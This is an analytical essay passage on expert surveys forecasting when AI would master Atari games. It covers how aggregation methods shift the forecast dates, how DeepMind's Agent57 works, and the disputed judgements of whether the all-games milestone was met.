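Brundage forecast Atari scores by extending a graph, whereas Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers. In May and June 2016 they emailed all 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The survey took about 12 minutes, and they offered payment for taking part. They left the topic out of the invitation so that people with strong views on AI would not be more likely to reply. They asked only for "current best guesses", according to the *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire from AI Impacts, the research project where Grace worked.

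The survey mainly asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years, which is too far off to check soon. The organisers also asked when 32 narrower milestones, two of them about Atari, would become feasible. Respondents as a group expected 20 of the 32 to be feasible within ten years, and Grace and colleagues noted that these nearer forecasts would provide evidence of the experts' reliability.

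Each respondent saw a random subset of the milestones, between three and four on average, and 24 to 52 people answered each one. A statistician was therefore as likely to get an Atari question as someone who trained game-playing agents, and probably only a handful of people answered both Atari questions.

### What the 2016 questions asked

The all-games milestone was to outperform professional testers on every Atari game, and the 20-minute milestone was to "outperform human novices on 50% of Atari games" after 20 minutes of practice. Neither allowed game-specific knowledge. The 20-minute milestone is easier in that the opponents are beginners and half the games are enough. Its limit on practice makes it much harder in another respect, since an agent could meet the all-games milestone after decades of play.

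Respondents had to estimate when each milestone would become feasible, meaning that a leading lab could achieve it within a year. According to the full wording in Grace, they also had to ignore whether a lab would choose to attempt it. A respondent who thought that nobody would bother with the last few Atari games was supposed to disregard that when answering.

The survey had several other milestones about games, and the answers show how hard respondents thought the Atari ones were:

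| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Respondents | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 39 | 3 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 37 | 3.6 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 24 | 6 |
| Beat novices at half the Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 33 | 6.6 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 38 | 8.8 |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a novice, after under 10 minutes of play | 44 | 12.4 |
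| Beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as they have | 42 | 17.6 |

Respondents expected a program to beat the best StarCraft players almost three years before one could outscore the testers on every Atari game. They may have thought that a lab could concentrate on StarCraft, whereas "all Atari games" included every difficult game. They also expected the 20-minute Atari milestone almost six years before the similar milestone for a random computer game, even though the program in the random-game question could train on other games first. Different people answered each question, so small gaps in the table, such as the one between the two Atari milestones, may be due to chance.

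### Two ways of asking for a date

The organisers used two framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents said in how many years the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. (Grace and colleagues print the middle figure as 25 years, but both Grace and Zhang and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, have 20.)

People with settled beliefs should give equivalent answers whether they are asked for dates or probabilities, but respondents did not. Zhang and colleagues publish the raw answers to the all-games question. The 18 people given fixed probabilities had median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 17.5 years for 90%. The 19 people given fixed years had median answers of 50% within 10 years, 60% within 20 and 90% within 50. The two groups' medians matched at 10 years, but the first group's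 reached 90% in under 18 years, while the second group's was only 60% at 20 years.

Grace counts one more answer in each group and reports medians of 5, 10 and 15 years for the fixed-probabilities framing. Adding one answer to a group of 18 can move the median from 17.5 to 15 years.

Each person answered in only one framing, so nobody contradicted themselves. The two groups were small and might have disagreed by chance, but the pattern recurred across the survey. AI Impacts' *Some survey results* reports that people gave later forecasts in the fixed-years framing for most tasks and occupations, and mostly did so in earlier trials with online workers too. For HLMI, the median respondent put the 50% date 40 years away, but the median probability given to HLMI within 40 years was 30%.

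The effect reappeared in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues asked about a similar definition of HLMI. They report that the fixed-probabilities framing made timelines 57% shorter, but their coefficient, −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to a reduction of about 43%. They could not explain the effect and called for research into it. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which framing gives more accurate forecasts, so they used both and averaged the results.

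### From three answers to a group forecast

Grace and colleagues combined the two kinds of answer by turning each person's answers into a curve showing the chance that the milestone will be feasible by each future year. Both kinds give points on this curve. For example, answering "10 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50% gives the same point as answering "50%" when asked the chance within 10 years.

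They chose a gamma curve, which starts at zero, rises, and approaches 100%. It has two settings. The scale, θ, stretches or shrinks the curve along the time axis, and the shape, k, determines how spread out the forecast is for its distance, with a high shape giving a narrow range of dates. When k is a whole number, the chance by year t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!), where x = t/θ

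Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers, choosing the shape and scale that minimised the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the answers. They then averaged the curves year by year, so the group's chance for 2025 was the mean of every respondent's chance for 2025. The group's 50% date was the year in which this average reached 50%. They list that date as a "median", but it isn't the middle respondent's answer.

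Zhang and colleagues fitted the same curves but combined them differently. They used the median parameters method, drawing one curve with the median shape and the median scale.

An invented example shows how far apart the two methods can be. Suppose that three respondents, Anna, Ben and Clara, give the answers below, in years from now and rounded, and that the fitted curves have the settings shown:

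| | 10% | 50% | 90% | Shape | Scale | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 99% |
| Ben | 1 | 7 | 23 | 1 | 10 | 63% |
| Clara | 16 | 28 | 46 | 6 | 5 | 2% |
| Median of the raw answers | 2 | 7 | 23 | – | – | – |
| Averaged curves | 2 | 8 | 36 | – | – | 55% |
| Median parameters | 9 | 18 | 33 | 4 | 5 | 14% |

Averaging gives an early date for a 50% chance because a few confident people can raise the average. After eight years Anna is 96% sure and Ben 55% sure, so the average is just over 50% even though Clara still thinks the milestone is almost impossible. Her doubts greatly delay the date when the average reaches 90%.

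The median-parameters curve has the shape of Anna, the most optimistic respondent, because 4 is the middle of 1, 4 and 6. It has the scale of Clara, the most pessimistic, because 5 is the middle of 1, 5 and 10. The resulting curve matches none of the three respondents' forecasts. Two of them put the chance within ten years at 63% or more, but this curve gives 14%.

### Three dates from one set of answers

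The 2016 answers to the all-games question showed the same pattern. The median of the raw fixed-probabilities answers was ten years, or 2026, which is the date Grace used in 2020. The averaged curves reached 50% probability after 8.8 years, in early 2025. Zhang and colleagues got late 2033 using median parameters.

The raw median uses only about half the respondents and no curves. It is close to the averaged date, partly because the fixed-years group also gave a median chance of 50% at ten years. Both groups' typical answers correspond to 2026, so 2033 is the date that needs explaining.

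The most likely explanation is that the two framings produced very different curves. A gamma curve through the median fixed-probabilities answers (5, 10 and 17.5 years) has a shape of about 4 and a scale of under three years, while one through the median fixed-years answers (50%, 60% and 90%) has a shape below 1 and a scale of decades. Both reach 50% at around ten years, but a curve that combines the median shape and median scale of such a mixture need not. The published dates imply a median shape of about 3 and a median scale of about 6.5 years, which put the 50% point 17 years away. This can't be confirmed because Zhang and colleagues don't list each respondent's settings, but the example of Anna, Ben and Clara shows that the method can shift the 50% point in this way.

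Other milestones showed the same pattern as Atari. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed 20 of the 2016 milestones, and for 16 of them, taking the median of respondents' parameters gave a later 50% date than averaging their curves. The gap was 11 years for composing a top-40 song and just over one year for Angry Birds, where respondents mostly agreed.

They had planned to average the curves but used median parameters instead. Earlier research had found that median parameters gave more accurate forecasts, and the method is simpler to compute and less sensitive to extreme answers. They disclosed the change and published both sets of results in the supplement. But their main text gives only the late-2033 date for the 2016 Atari forecast, which makes the experts' prediction look much later than it does in the original paper.

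DeepMind announced Agent57 in March 2020, five years before the averaged date and more than 13 years before the median parameters date. The averaged curve had passed 25% in mid-2019, so the group had given the milestone a little over a one-in-four chance of happening by March 2020. The median parameters curve gives it only 2% or 3%. Agent57's arrival is not very surprising under the averaged curve, but under the median parameters curve it suggests that the forecasters misjudged the field.

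### The 2019 survey

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had worked on the 2016 survey, ran another with new colleagues in 2019. They contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences and received 524 responses (20%), of which 296 were usable for forecasting. Each person forecast three milestones. The question about all Atari games was answered by 36 people, 21 in the fixed-probabilities framing and 15 in the fixed-years framing. The survey did not include the 20-minute question, so it has no forecast to compare with the 2016 one.

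Zhang and colleagues changed the question in three ways:

- They asked when the milestone would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would become feasible, because a published result is easier to verify than a lab's unused ability.
- They replaced the ban on game-specific knowledge with a requirement that the system had learned every game from scratch, "without human demonstrations", meaning recordings of people playing that an agent can imitate.
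- In the fixed-years framing, they asked about 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50.

The new condition settles whether demonstrations are allowed, but it is less clear about other help, such as telling the agent which buttons a game uses or adjusting its settings for each game. Someone who had read "no game-specific knowledge" as ruling out all such help might have found the 2019 version easier to satisfy.

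Because feasibility comes before achievement, Zhang and colleagues argued that if the 2019 date was earlier than the 2016 one, researchers must have changed their minds. That argument holds for a milestone whose wording is otherwise identical. For Atari, part of the shift could come from the looser condition, the new choice of years, or the different respondents. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* makes a similar complaint about the 2019 survey in general, that its rewording means much of its data can't be directly compared with the 2016 data.

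The dates did get earlier, but by how much depends on the method. In this table the decimals are fractions of a year, so 2033.7 is around September 2033:

| Survey and method | 25% date | 50% date | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, averaged curves | 2019.6 | 2025.3 | 2038.0 |
| 2016, median parameters | 2027.5 | 2033.7 | 2042.0 |
| 2019, averaged curves | 2021.2 | 2023.0 | 2026.3 |
| 2019, median parameters | 2022.7 | 2024.3 | 2026.4 |

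The 50% date moved more than nine years earlier with median parameters and a little over two years earlier with averaged curves. Most of the apparent change in researchers' views therefore comes from the very late date that median parameters produced from the 2016 answers.

Zhang and colleagues used the median parameters curves to test whether the difference was statistically significant. Atari was one of only three milestones with a significant change on a test based on the total area between the two curves (p = 0.0012). Its change was not significant on a test based only on the largest vertical gap between the curves (p = 0.08). Neither test evaluates the choice of method for combining answers.

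In 2019 the choice of method mattered much less, because respondents agreed more. The raw median for a 50% chance was four years, or late 2023, so all three methods give dates within about 16 months of each other. The middle half of the answers ran from two to five years, compared with five to 14 in 2016.

The two framings also differed in a new way over the short term. In the fixed-probabilities group, nobody put the 50% date less than two years away. In the fixed-years group, about a quarter gave the milestone a chance of 60% or more within one year, although the median was only 10%. At ten years the fixed-years group was less optimistic, with a median of 90%, which the other group had reached at eight years. The years offered, which now started at one instead of ten, may have influenced the answers. One fixed-years respondent gave a chance of zero even at ten years. No single gamma curve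 fits that answer best, because any curve that stays near zero for a decade fits it well.

The researchers were, on the whole, still too cautious. Zhang and colleagues say that respondents gave the 2024 date five to six months before DeepMind announced Agent57. That is true of those who answered in September and October 2019. But a technical error had left some questions out of part of the survey, and people completed a corrected version between 10 and 14 March 2020. DeepMind announced Agent57 later that month. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether any of the 36 Atari answers came from the second round. If any did, those respondents answered within about three weeks of the announcement, apparently unaware that it was coming.

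### What such small samples can support

A rough calculation shows how uncertain the raw medians are. If 18 people are a random sample of a larger population, there is about a 97% chance that the population's median lies between the fifth-lowest and fifth-highest of their answers. For the 50% question in 2016, those answers were about 5 and 15 years, so the typical researcher's date could have been anywhere from 2021 to 2031. For the 21 people who answered in 2019, the equivalent range is two to five years, or late 2021 to late 2024. This range lies inside the 2016 one, so the answers are weak evidence that the typical researcher's date had moved, though they are good evidence that researchers disagreed less in 2019.

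The calculation also assumes that respondents resembled non-respondents. In 2016 the respondents had fewer citations on average than a sample of non-respondents (2,741 against 4,528) and less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). Grace and colleagues considered these differences small. Neither survey shows whether researchers who worked on game-playing agents would have given different dates from everyone else.

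Asking the same people twice avoids comparing different samples. Zhang and colleagues recontacted everyone from the 2016 survey, but only three people answered the all-games question both times. Their combined 50% date, using median parameters, was early 2019 in the first survey and late 2021 in the second. Their date moved later, while the date for the full samples moved earlier. Their first date was also 14 years earlier than that of the 2016 group as a whole. Three people are too few to support conclusions about researchers in general, but their answers show how much a group forecast can depend on who gets the question.

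Pooling many milestones gives a better test of the forecasters than Atari alone. Zhang and colleagues used their median parameters curves to simulate how many of the 2016 milestones should have come true by January 2022. The average was 3.92, with a range of one to seven. They counted two, achieved by Agent57 and by Pluribus, a poker program, and the difference was not statistically significant. Interpolating between the published dates on averaged curves gives a higher expected total of about seven. Averaged curves therefore make the 2016 respondents look too optimistic overall, although they make the Atari forecast look reasonable. The count of two may be too low, because the 2016 question asked what was feasible and Zhang and colleagues counted only public achievements.

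A good or bad Atari forecast also gives little reason to trust or distrust forecasts about HLMI. Zhang and colleagues compared 782 milestone forecasts from 266 people in the 2019 survey with the same people's HLMI dates and found no significant correlation between expecting the narrow milestones early and expecting HLMI early.

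## Agent57 and the 2020 judgement that the milestone was met

On 31 March 2020 DeepMind announced that Agent57 had outscored the human baseline on all 57 standard games. The next day Katja Grace, who had helped run the 2016 survey, argued in a short post that the all-games milestone had probably been met, years earlier than the surveyed researchers had expected. Whether she was right depends partly on how the agent works and how narrowly it won some of the games.

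### The games that had resisted

By 2019 the best agents had median scores of about twenty times human level but still lost to the human baseline on several games. R2D2, a DeepMind agent with a short-term memory, beat the baseline on 52 games, and MuZero beat it on 51. MuZero's six failures were Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Venture, Skiing and Solaris. It scored zero on the first two and below random play on Skiing and Solaris. In DeepMind's announcement, Badia and colleagues named Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Skiing and Solaris as the games on which deep reinforcement learning had consistently failed.

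Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are hard because an agent may have to take hundreds of suitable actions before it earns any points. DQN explored by occasionally pressing a random button, which almost never produces such a sequence, so it had nothing to learn from. Pitfall also takes points away for mistakes. Random play scores −229, and both R2D2 and MuZero scored zero, probably because they learned to avoid penalties and do little else.

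In Skiing and Solaris, rewards arrive long after the actions that caused them. In Skiing, the player races downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. The game gives its whole reward at the finish, in proportion to the time taken. An agent that misses the second gate therefore gets a slightly lower reward at the end of the run and has to work out which of its many moves caused the loss.

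Agents built for exploration had already beaten the human baseline on some of these games, and others had used human demonstrations or handcrafted features, as an early version of Go-Explore did. Badia and colleagues wanted a single agent that could do this with the same settings for every game, without getting worse at the easy ones. Their previous agent, Never Give Up, had scored well on Pitfall but did no better than random play at Surround, a simple snake game that R2D2 played perfectly.

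### How Agent57 works

Like DQN, Agent57 estimates how many points each action will eventually bring. The main difference is that it learns 32 policies, or rules for choosing actions, at once. Each policy has its own settings for how much weight novelty gets and how far into the future points count.

Novelty enters through a curiosity bonus, which the agent calculates for itself and adds to the points from the game:

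reward for policy j = points from the game + βⱼ × curiosity bonus

The weight β runs from 0, for a policy that maximizes only the score, to 0.3 for the most exploratory one. If the agent enters a new room that earns no points but has a bonus of 2, the bonus adds 0.6 to the most exploratory policy's reward and nothing to the score-only policy's.

The bonus multiplies two measures of novelty. One compares the current screen with a memory of the current episode, so it fades quickly as the agent revisits the same places. The other measures how unfamiliar the screen is across all of training, and can raise the bonus by a factor of up to five. The agent compares only features of the screen that its actions can affect. Without this restriction, Badia and colleagues explained, an agent on a busy street could collect the bonus by standing still and watching the traffic.

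A policy's horizon, or how far ahead it takes points into account, depends on γ, the discount on later points. The most exploratory policies use 0.99 and the score-seeking one uses 0.9999. This small difference compounds because the discount applies again at every decision, 15 times a second. A penalty that arrives a minute after the mistake keeps 91% of its weight at 0.9999 and only about 0.01% at 0.99. An agent with the shorter horizon would give almost no weight to the penalty for missing a gate in Skiing.

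A long horizon does not help in every game. When Badia and colleagues gave R2D2 the 0.9999 setting on every game, its learning became very unstable. Agent57 therefore has a controller that chooses among the 32 policies before each episode. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing among 32 slot machines with unknown payouts. The controller favours the policies with the best game scores over the last 160 episodes, with an allowance for those it has seldom tried. Half the time it picks at random instead. It uses only recent scores because the policies keep improving, so old results soon become misleading.

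The controller learns from game points alone, so it comes to favour exploratory policies only if they end up finding points. In Skiing it soon settled on the longest horizon. In Hero, an adventure game, it tended to select high curiosity and a short horizon throughout. In Gravitar and Beam Rider it began with exploratory policies and moved towards score-seeking ones as training went on.

The other important change concerns the estimates. Never Give Up used one network to predict points and curiosity bonuses together, which worked badly when the two differed greatly in size. Agent57 trains two networks of the same design, one for each kind of reward, and adds their outputs with the policy's own weight β:

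total estimate = estimate of game points + βⱼ × estimate of curiosity bonuses

Badia and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a toy world, an empty room of 15 by 15 squares with one coin. Stepping on the coin earns one point and ends the episode. A policy that maximises points should walk straight to the coin, and a very exploratory policy should avoid it and visit every other square. With a single network, the points policy got worse at reaching the coin as the researchers raised the weight on curiosity. With two networks, it continued to perform well. Surround has a similar structure, since trapping the opponent earns a point but sends the player back to the start. In that game, switching to two networks raised Never Give Up's score from the level of random play to nearly perfect.

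Finally, the researchers doubled the stretch of play over which the network's short-term memory learns, from 80 decisions (about five seconds) to 160 (about eleven seconds). This helped most in Solaris, where Agent57 averaged 17,254 points with the shorter stretch and 44,200 with the longer one.

DeepMind tested these changes on ten difficult games. Adding the controller to R2D2 raised its average capped score by close to 20%, and removing the separate networks from Agent57 lowered its average by more than 20%. Agent57 beat the human baseline on all ten games with either the shorter or the longer memory stretch. No version missing either the controller or the separate networks beat the baseline on all ten.

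### The narrowest wins and what they cost

The table shows Agent57's five lowest human-normalised scores, followed by the other three of the four games that earlier agents had struggled with. The ± column shows how much results varied, presumably across the six training runs that Badia and colleagues averaged.

| Game | Random play | Human baseline | Agent57 | ± | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
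| Skiing | −17,098.1 | −4,336.9 | −4,202.6 | 607.9 | 101% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 32.6 | 0.7 | 110% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 79,716.5 | 29,515.5 | 115% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 0.5 | 117% |
| Surround | −10.0 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 118% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753.3 | 9,352.0 | 2,939.8 | 197% |
| Pitfall | −229.4 | 6,463.7 | 18,756.0 | 9,783.9 | 284% |
| Solaris | 1,236.3 | 12,326.7 | 44,199.9 | 8,055.5 | 387% |

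Freeway, Pong and Surround are low on this scale mainly because the games cap the score. Skiing is also capped, at −3,272, so a perfect player would reach only 108%. But on Skiing and Private Eye, the variation across the six runs is several times larger than the margin over the human, so some runs probably scored below the human.

Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames per game, or 2.6 years of continuous play. The other six took far longer. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or 41 years, about 180,000 times the tester's two hours of practice. Fan puts the full training at 100 billion frames, whereas *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's scores at 90 billion, which is 47.5 years per game and about 2,700 years across all 57 games.

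Early in training, after 1 billion frames (about six months of play), Agent57 beat the human baseline on only three of the first 12 games in alphabetical order, Alien to Boxing. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* introduced an agent called MEME that beat the baseline on all 12 after 200 million frames, so the training needed to reach this level on most games fell quickly once researchers worked on reducing it.

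This much practice doesn't count against the milestone, because the 2016 question set no limit on it. A lab with enough computers also doesn't have to wait 41 years. Agent57 ran 256 copies of each game at once, and at the reported speeds 78 billion frames would take between three days and two weeks, depending on whether a "step" in those figures means four frames or one.

### Grace's first test: professional testers

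Grace divided the question into four tests, which a lab had to have passed already or be able to pass within a year. The first was whether Agent57 had outperformed professional game testers. She relied on the 2015 DQN paper for 49 of the games and guessed that the other eight met a similar standard.

She also questioned the testers' skill. They had only two hours to practise, nobody described them as top players, and a quick search for a few of the games turned up higher scores online, although those players may have had more time per game. She concluded that the answer "looks like yes", at least for the 49 games.

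The low human baseline is a weak objection to her verdict. Badia and colleagues concede that the baseline may understate what people can do, but the survey asked about professional testers, so an agent that beats them meets the milestone even if it loses to record holders.

The eight untraced games are a bigger problem than Grace's post suggests, because they include Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing, three of the four games that had held up the whole field. These three are not among the 49 in the 2015 paper, and nobody has shown that their human scores came from a professional tester. This hardly matters for Pitfall and Solaris, where Agent57 scored about three and four times the baseline. But it beat the Skiing baseline by only 1%, so a slightly better human would have reversed the result. Grace's guess about the eight games is reasonable, since researchers use the scores for all 57 as one set,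 but it is unconfirmed.

### Her second test: game-specific knowledge

Grace wrote that, as far as she could tell, the system used no game-specific knowledge "under likely meanings of this somewhat ambiguous term". She added that she knew little about the technical details and invited others to comment.

The Agent57 paper supports her on the details. Badia and colleagues gave the agent all 18 joystick actions in every game, not just the ones that game uses. Unlike DQN, Agent57 got no training signal when it lost a life. They used no human demonstrations and kept the same settings for all 57 games. The controller ends up treating Skiing and Hero differently, but it learns to do so by playing.

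Grace's conclusion seems right here, and there is better support for it than she gave. Agent57 has the same 32 policies to choose from in every game and no indication of which to use. A strict judge could object that knowledge of particular games entered through the designers, who knew that Skiing needed a long horizon and Montezuma's Revenge needed exploration and included policies for both. But if building a method after seeing where earlier ones failed counted as using game-specific knowledge, almost no research on a public benchmark could meet the condition, and the survey's respondents probably did not mean that.

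### Her third test: all Atari games

Agent57 had passed this test if the respondents meant only the standard set of 57 games. If they meant every Atari 2600 game, Grace had to extrapolate from those 57 to the hundreds of others. The survey's definition of "feasible" allowed this, because it required only that a leading lab could do it within a year.

She argued that a lab could do it, since Bellemare and colleagues had chosen most of their games at random and doing well on a random sample suggests doing well on the rest. She saw nothing in their filters that would make the chosen games particularly easy.

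The sample size limits the strength of this evidence. She thought that 50 of the 57 games came from the random draw, but the number was 46. If 6 of the 123 listed games were beyond Agent57, a random draw of 46 would miss all six about 6% of the time. With ten such games, it would miss them all less than 1% of the time. Success on every sampled game is therefore good evidence that Agent57 could play the great majority of the listed games, but it cannot rule out a few exceptions, and the question's wording is "all".

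Grace herself raised the more serious objection, that researchers had been working on these particular games for about eight years and their methods might suit this set better than another. If different games had been drawn, the field might have needed different methods, and closing the gap might take more than a year. She thought this wasn't very likely.

The Agent57 paper gives some reason to worry about it more than she did. Badia and colleagues measured each change on ten games chosen because they had been difficult for agents, and all ten belong to the set on which they then reported success. Bellemare and colleagues had wanted researchers to adjust their methods on one set of games and test them on another. Recent results also suggest that agents would fail in new ways on new games. MuZero, R2D2 and Never Give Up each beat the human baseline on 51 or 52 games, but they did not fail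 on the same ones.

The definition of "feasible" resolves much of this. A lab that found Agent57 failing on a dozen unfamiliar games would have a year to fix it, with far more experience than researchers had in 2012. The wording also doesn't require a single agent for every game, so the lab could use R2D2 where Agent57 struggled. A well-funded lab could probably have beaten a tester with two hours' practice at nearly every Atari 2600 game by April 2021. Winning at every game is plausible, but nobody has checked, and Grace presented it as a guess.

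### Her fourth test: anything else wrong

On the last test, Grace wrote that she knew of no other problem and suggested waiting a few weeks to see whether anything came up. Her post on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 April drew two comments, neither of which disputed the Atari verdict. Peter Hurford asked why Angry Birds, another of the survey's games, seemed harder than expected. Niel Bowerman guessed that no major lab had tried it with enough computing power, and wondered how Agent57 or MuZero would do. His guess illustrates how a milestone defined by what is "feasible" can be met without anyone noticing.

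Badia and colleagues let Agent57 play for up to 30 minutes per episode, while the 2015 human tester played for five, and in some games the extra time could multiply a score by six. This can't explain Frostbite, where Agent57 scored 541,281 against the human's 4,335. But in about 17 of the 57 games, its normalised score was no more than roughly six times the human baseline, a margin that extra time could account for. The closest results are mostly unaffected, because Skiing ends at the finish line and Pong ends when one side reaches 21.

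Agent57 also played without "sticky actions", an emulator option that repeats the previous action at random moments so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising an exact sequence of moves. It did start each game after a short random pause, which is a weaker protection. The survey question did not mention time limits or sticky actions, but a human tester's reflexes vary from one moment to the next, and a tester can't replay a memorised sequence perfectly.

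The choice of which scores to report matters most for Skiing. The researchers tracked the average score over six runs throughout training and published its highest point. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports lower scores for Agent57 on all 12 games from Alien to Boxing, typically by about a tenth and in Berzerk by almost half. Those figures may come from the end of training or from new runs. The difference doesn't matter on these 12 games, because Agent57 is far above the human baseline either way. On Skiing, a drop of little more than one percentage point would have put it below the baseline, and the headline result would have been 56 games out of 57.

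The best reply is that other agents in the same paper also beat the human score of −4,337 on Skiing. R2D2 with the controller averaged −3,851, Never Give Up with the controller averaged −4,052, and Agent57 with the shorter memory stretch averaged −4,279. The comparison is close, and one other version of R2D2, with a fixed long horizon, fell just short. Badia and colleagues write that it surpassed the baseline, but their table lists its score as −4,596. Even if Agent57's own win on Skiing was partly luck, a lab with these methods could very probably have beaten the baseline reliably within a year, which is all the 2016 question required.

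### "More likely than not" and the firmer ruling of 2022

After all four tests, Grace concluded only that it was "more likely than not" that the task was now feasible. She had identified no remaining objection, but each test had ended in an impression or a guess, and the doubts add up. If she had been 90% sure of each of the four, and the doubts were independent, she would have been about 66% sure of all four together. She also advised waiting for more of the survey's milestones to resolve before drawing conclusions about the experts' longer-term forecasts.

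Zhang and colleagues were firmer two years later. In a short passage, they listed Agent57's result among the milestones that had "been achieved". They gave no tests or probability and did not discuss the hundreds of other games. Their co-author Allan Dafoe had worked on both surveys and by 2022 listed DeepMind among his affiliations.

Zhang and colleagues' ruling is harder to defend than Grace's, although they stated it with more confidence. They counted the milestone as met for the 2019 survey as well, which asked when somebody would achieve it and make it public. Under that wording, it is not enough that a lab could extend the result from 57 games to the rest within a year. The ruling therefore depends on reading "all Atari games" as the standard 57. That reading is natural for machine learning researchers, but they did not say they were using it.

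Zhang and colleagues judged the StarCraft milestone more strictly than the Atari one. They left it open because DeepMind's AlphaStar, though in the top 0.15% of players on the European server, had not beaten the very best. They read the poker milestone loosely, as they had read "all Atari games". The 2016 question was about winning the World Series of Poker, and they counted Pluribus, which had beaten elite professionals at one form of the game. Grace had hesitated over the same result in 2020 because the World Series includes several forms of poker. Other judges took the opposite view of the Atari milestone in 2023.

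### How early the result was

If Grace and Zhang and colleagues were right to count Agent57, the milestone arrived before every published 50% date. How much earlier depends on the survey and the method used to combine its answers. The last column of the table below gives a rough estimate, based on the published dates and answers, of the chance each forecast gave to the milestone happening by the end of March 2020.

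| Forecast | 50% date | Agent57 early by | Chance by March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, averaged curves | early 2025 | 5 years | just over 25% |
| 2016, median of raw answers | mid-2026 | 6 years | 5% or 30%, depending on framing |
| 2016, median parameters | late 2033 | 13.5 years | 2% |
| 2019, averaged curves | start of 2023 | nearly 3 years | under 25% |
| 2019, median of raw answers | late 2023 | 3.5 years | 10% or less |
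| 2019, median parameters | early 2024 | 4 years | under 1% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the result with a forecast date of late 2033, which makes the 2016 respondents look badly wrong. But the averaged probability curves from the same answers put the chance of meeting the milestone that early at more than one in four.

Grace used the raw answers, in which the median respondent gave the milestone a 10% chance of being met by 2021, and Agent57 arrived before then. She warned that only 19 people had given a 10% date. Those 19 were the half of the sample asked for dates, while the other half were asked for probabilities. A curve through the first group's median answers gives the milestone about a 5% chance by March 2020, and a curve through the second group's gives it about 30%. Both groups put an even chance at ten years, but the result is a surprise only by the answers of the group asked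 for dates. The wording of the question therefore made almost as much difference as the method of combining the answers.

Counting years can mislead, as the 2019 rows show. By median parameters, the 2019 forecast missed by four years and the 2016 forecast by more than 13, but the 2019 forecast did worse when measured by probability. Its respondents answered about six months before the announcement, and their curve gave less than a 1% chance of the milestone being met so soon. Agent57 built on published agents that already beat the baseline on 51 and 52 games, so people who followed that work closely might have expected an agent to beat it on the remaining games soon. Few of the 36 respondents seem to have followed the work that closely.

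The 2016 forecasts were also about when the milestone would be feasible, which comes before any announcement. If DeepMind could have built Agent57 within a year from March 2019, the milestone was met by March 2019 under the survey's definition. The forecast error would then grow to about six years for the averaged curves and 14.5 years for the median parameters, and the forecast chances of meeting the milestone by that date would fall to a little under 25% and about 1%.

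## The 2023 judgements that the milestone was unmet, and the surveys that kept asking

Grace in 2020 and Zhang and colleagues in 2022 both counted Agent57 as having reached the all-games milestone. In 2023 two writers who graded the whole 2016 survey disagreed. Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities marked both Atari milestones false in March, and the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander listed both as not achieved in June. Meanwhile, the organisers of the original survey put the same two questions to new groups of researchers, who typically answered that both milestones were still years away.

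### Two verdicts without published reasons

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, assessed how well the researchers had predicted the survey's 32 narrower milestones. The survey had asked when each would become feasible. Levermore could not see what labs could do in private, so he checked whether anyone had publicly met each milestone by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because feasibility allows a lab a year to do the work, he treated the results as showing what had been feasible five and a half years after the survey. He counted ten milestones as met and 22 as unmet, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 met.

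His post does not discuss the Atari verdicts, as he put his reasons for each milestone in a separate appendix. Alexander gives no reasons either in *Through a Glass Darkly*, in the magazine Asterisk, and says only that the grading is "hard and subjective". The reasoning below is therefore a reconstruction.

Levermore most likely judged the milestone unmet because he took "all Atari games" literally and required a public demonstration. Agent57 had played 57 of more than 500 games. Grace had dealt with the remaining games by arguing that a lab could probably master them within a year, but a judge who counts only published achievements can't use that argument. If this is what Levermore did, his verdict doesn't contradict Grace's, because hers didn't require a demonstration. He acknowledged that his method probably undercounted what labs could do.

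Levermore applied a similarly strict standard to StarCraft. He first marked that milestone as met, then changed it to unmet after deciding that "the best human players" meant the very best.

He knew about Agent57, because in a comment under his post he described asking ChatGPT to imagine watching it play Montezuma's Revenge for ten seconds. He thought the commentary was very clear. ChatGPT also explained its own moves well in a game of Scrabble, and the two examples just about convinced him that AI had met another milestone, explaining a machine's moves in any computer game that machines play well. He was extrapolating from one real game and one imaginary one to all games, which is much bolder than Grace's extrapolation. If he had been as generous about the Atari milestone, he would have judged that Agent57 met it.

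In another comment he guessed that, if the top labs had tried a year earlier, they would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two of four neglected milestones by then. One of the four was apparently the 20-minute Atari milestone, but the all-games milestone was not among them. He may have considered it harder or not thought of it.

His real disagreement is with Zhang and colleagues, who also required a public achievement but accepted 57 games as enough. They probably reached different verdicts because they read the word "all" differently, since no new evidence about Agent57 separates the two verdicts.

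### How the wording changed

Both writers shortened the milestones for their tables:

| | All-games milestone | 20-minute milestone |
|---|---|---|
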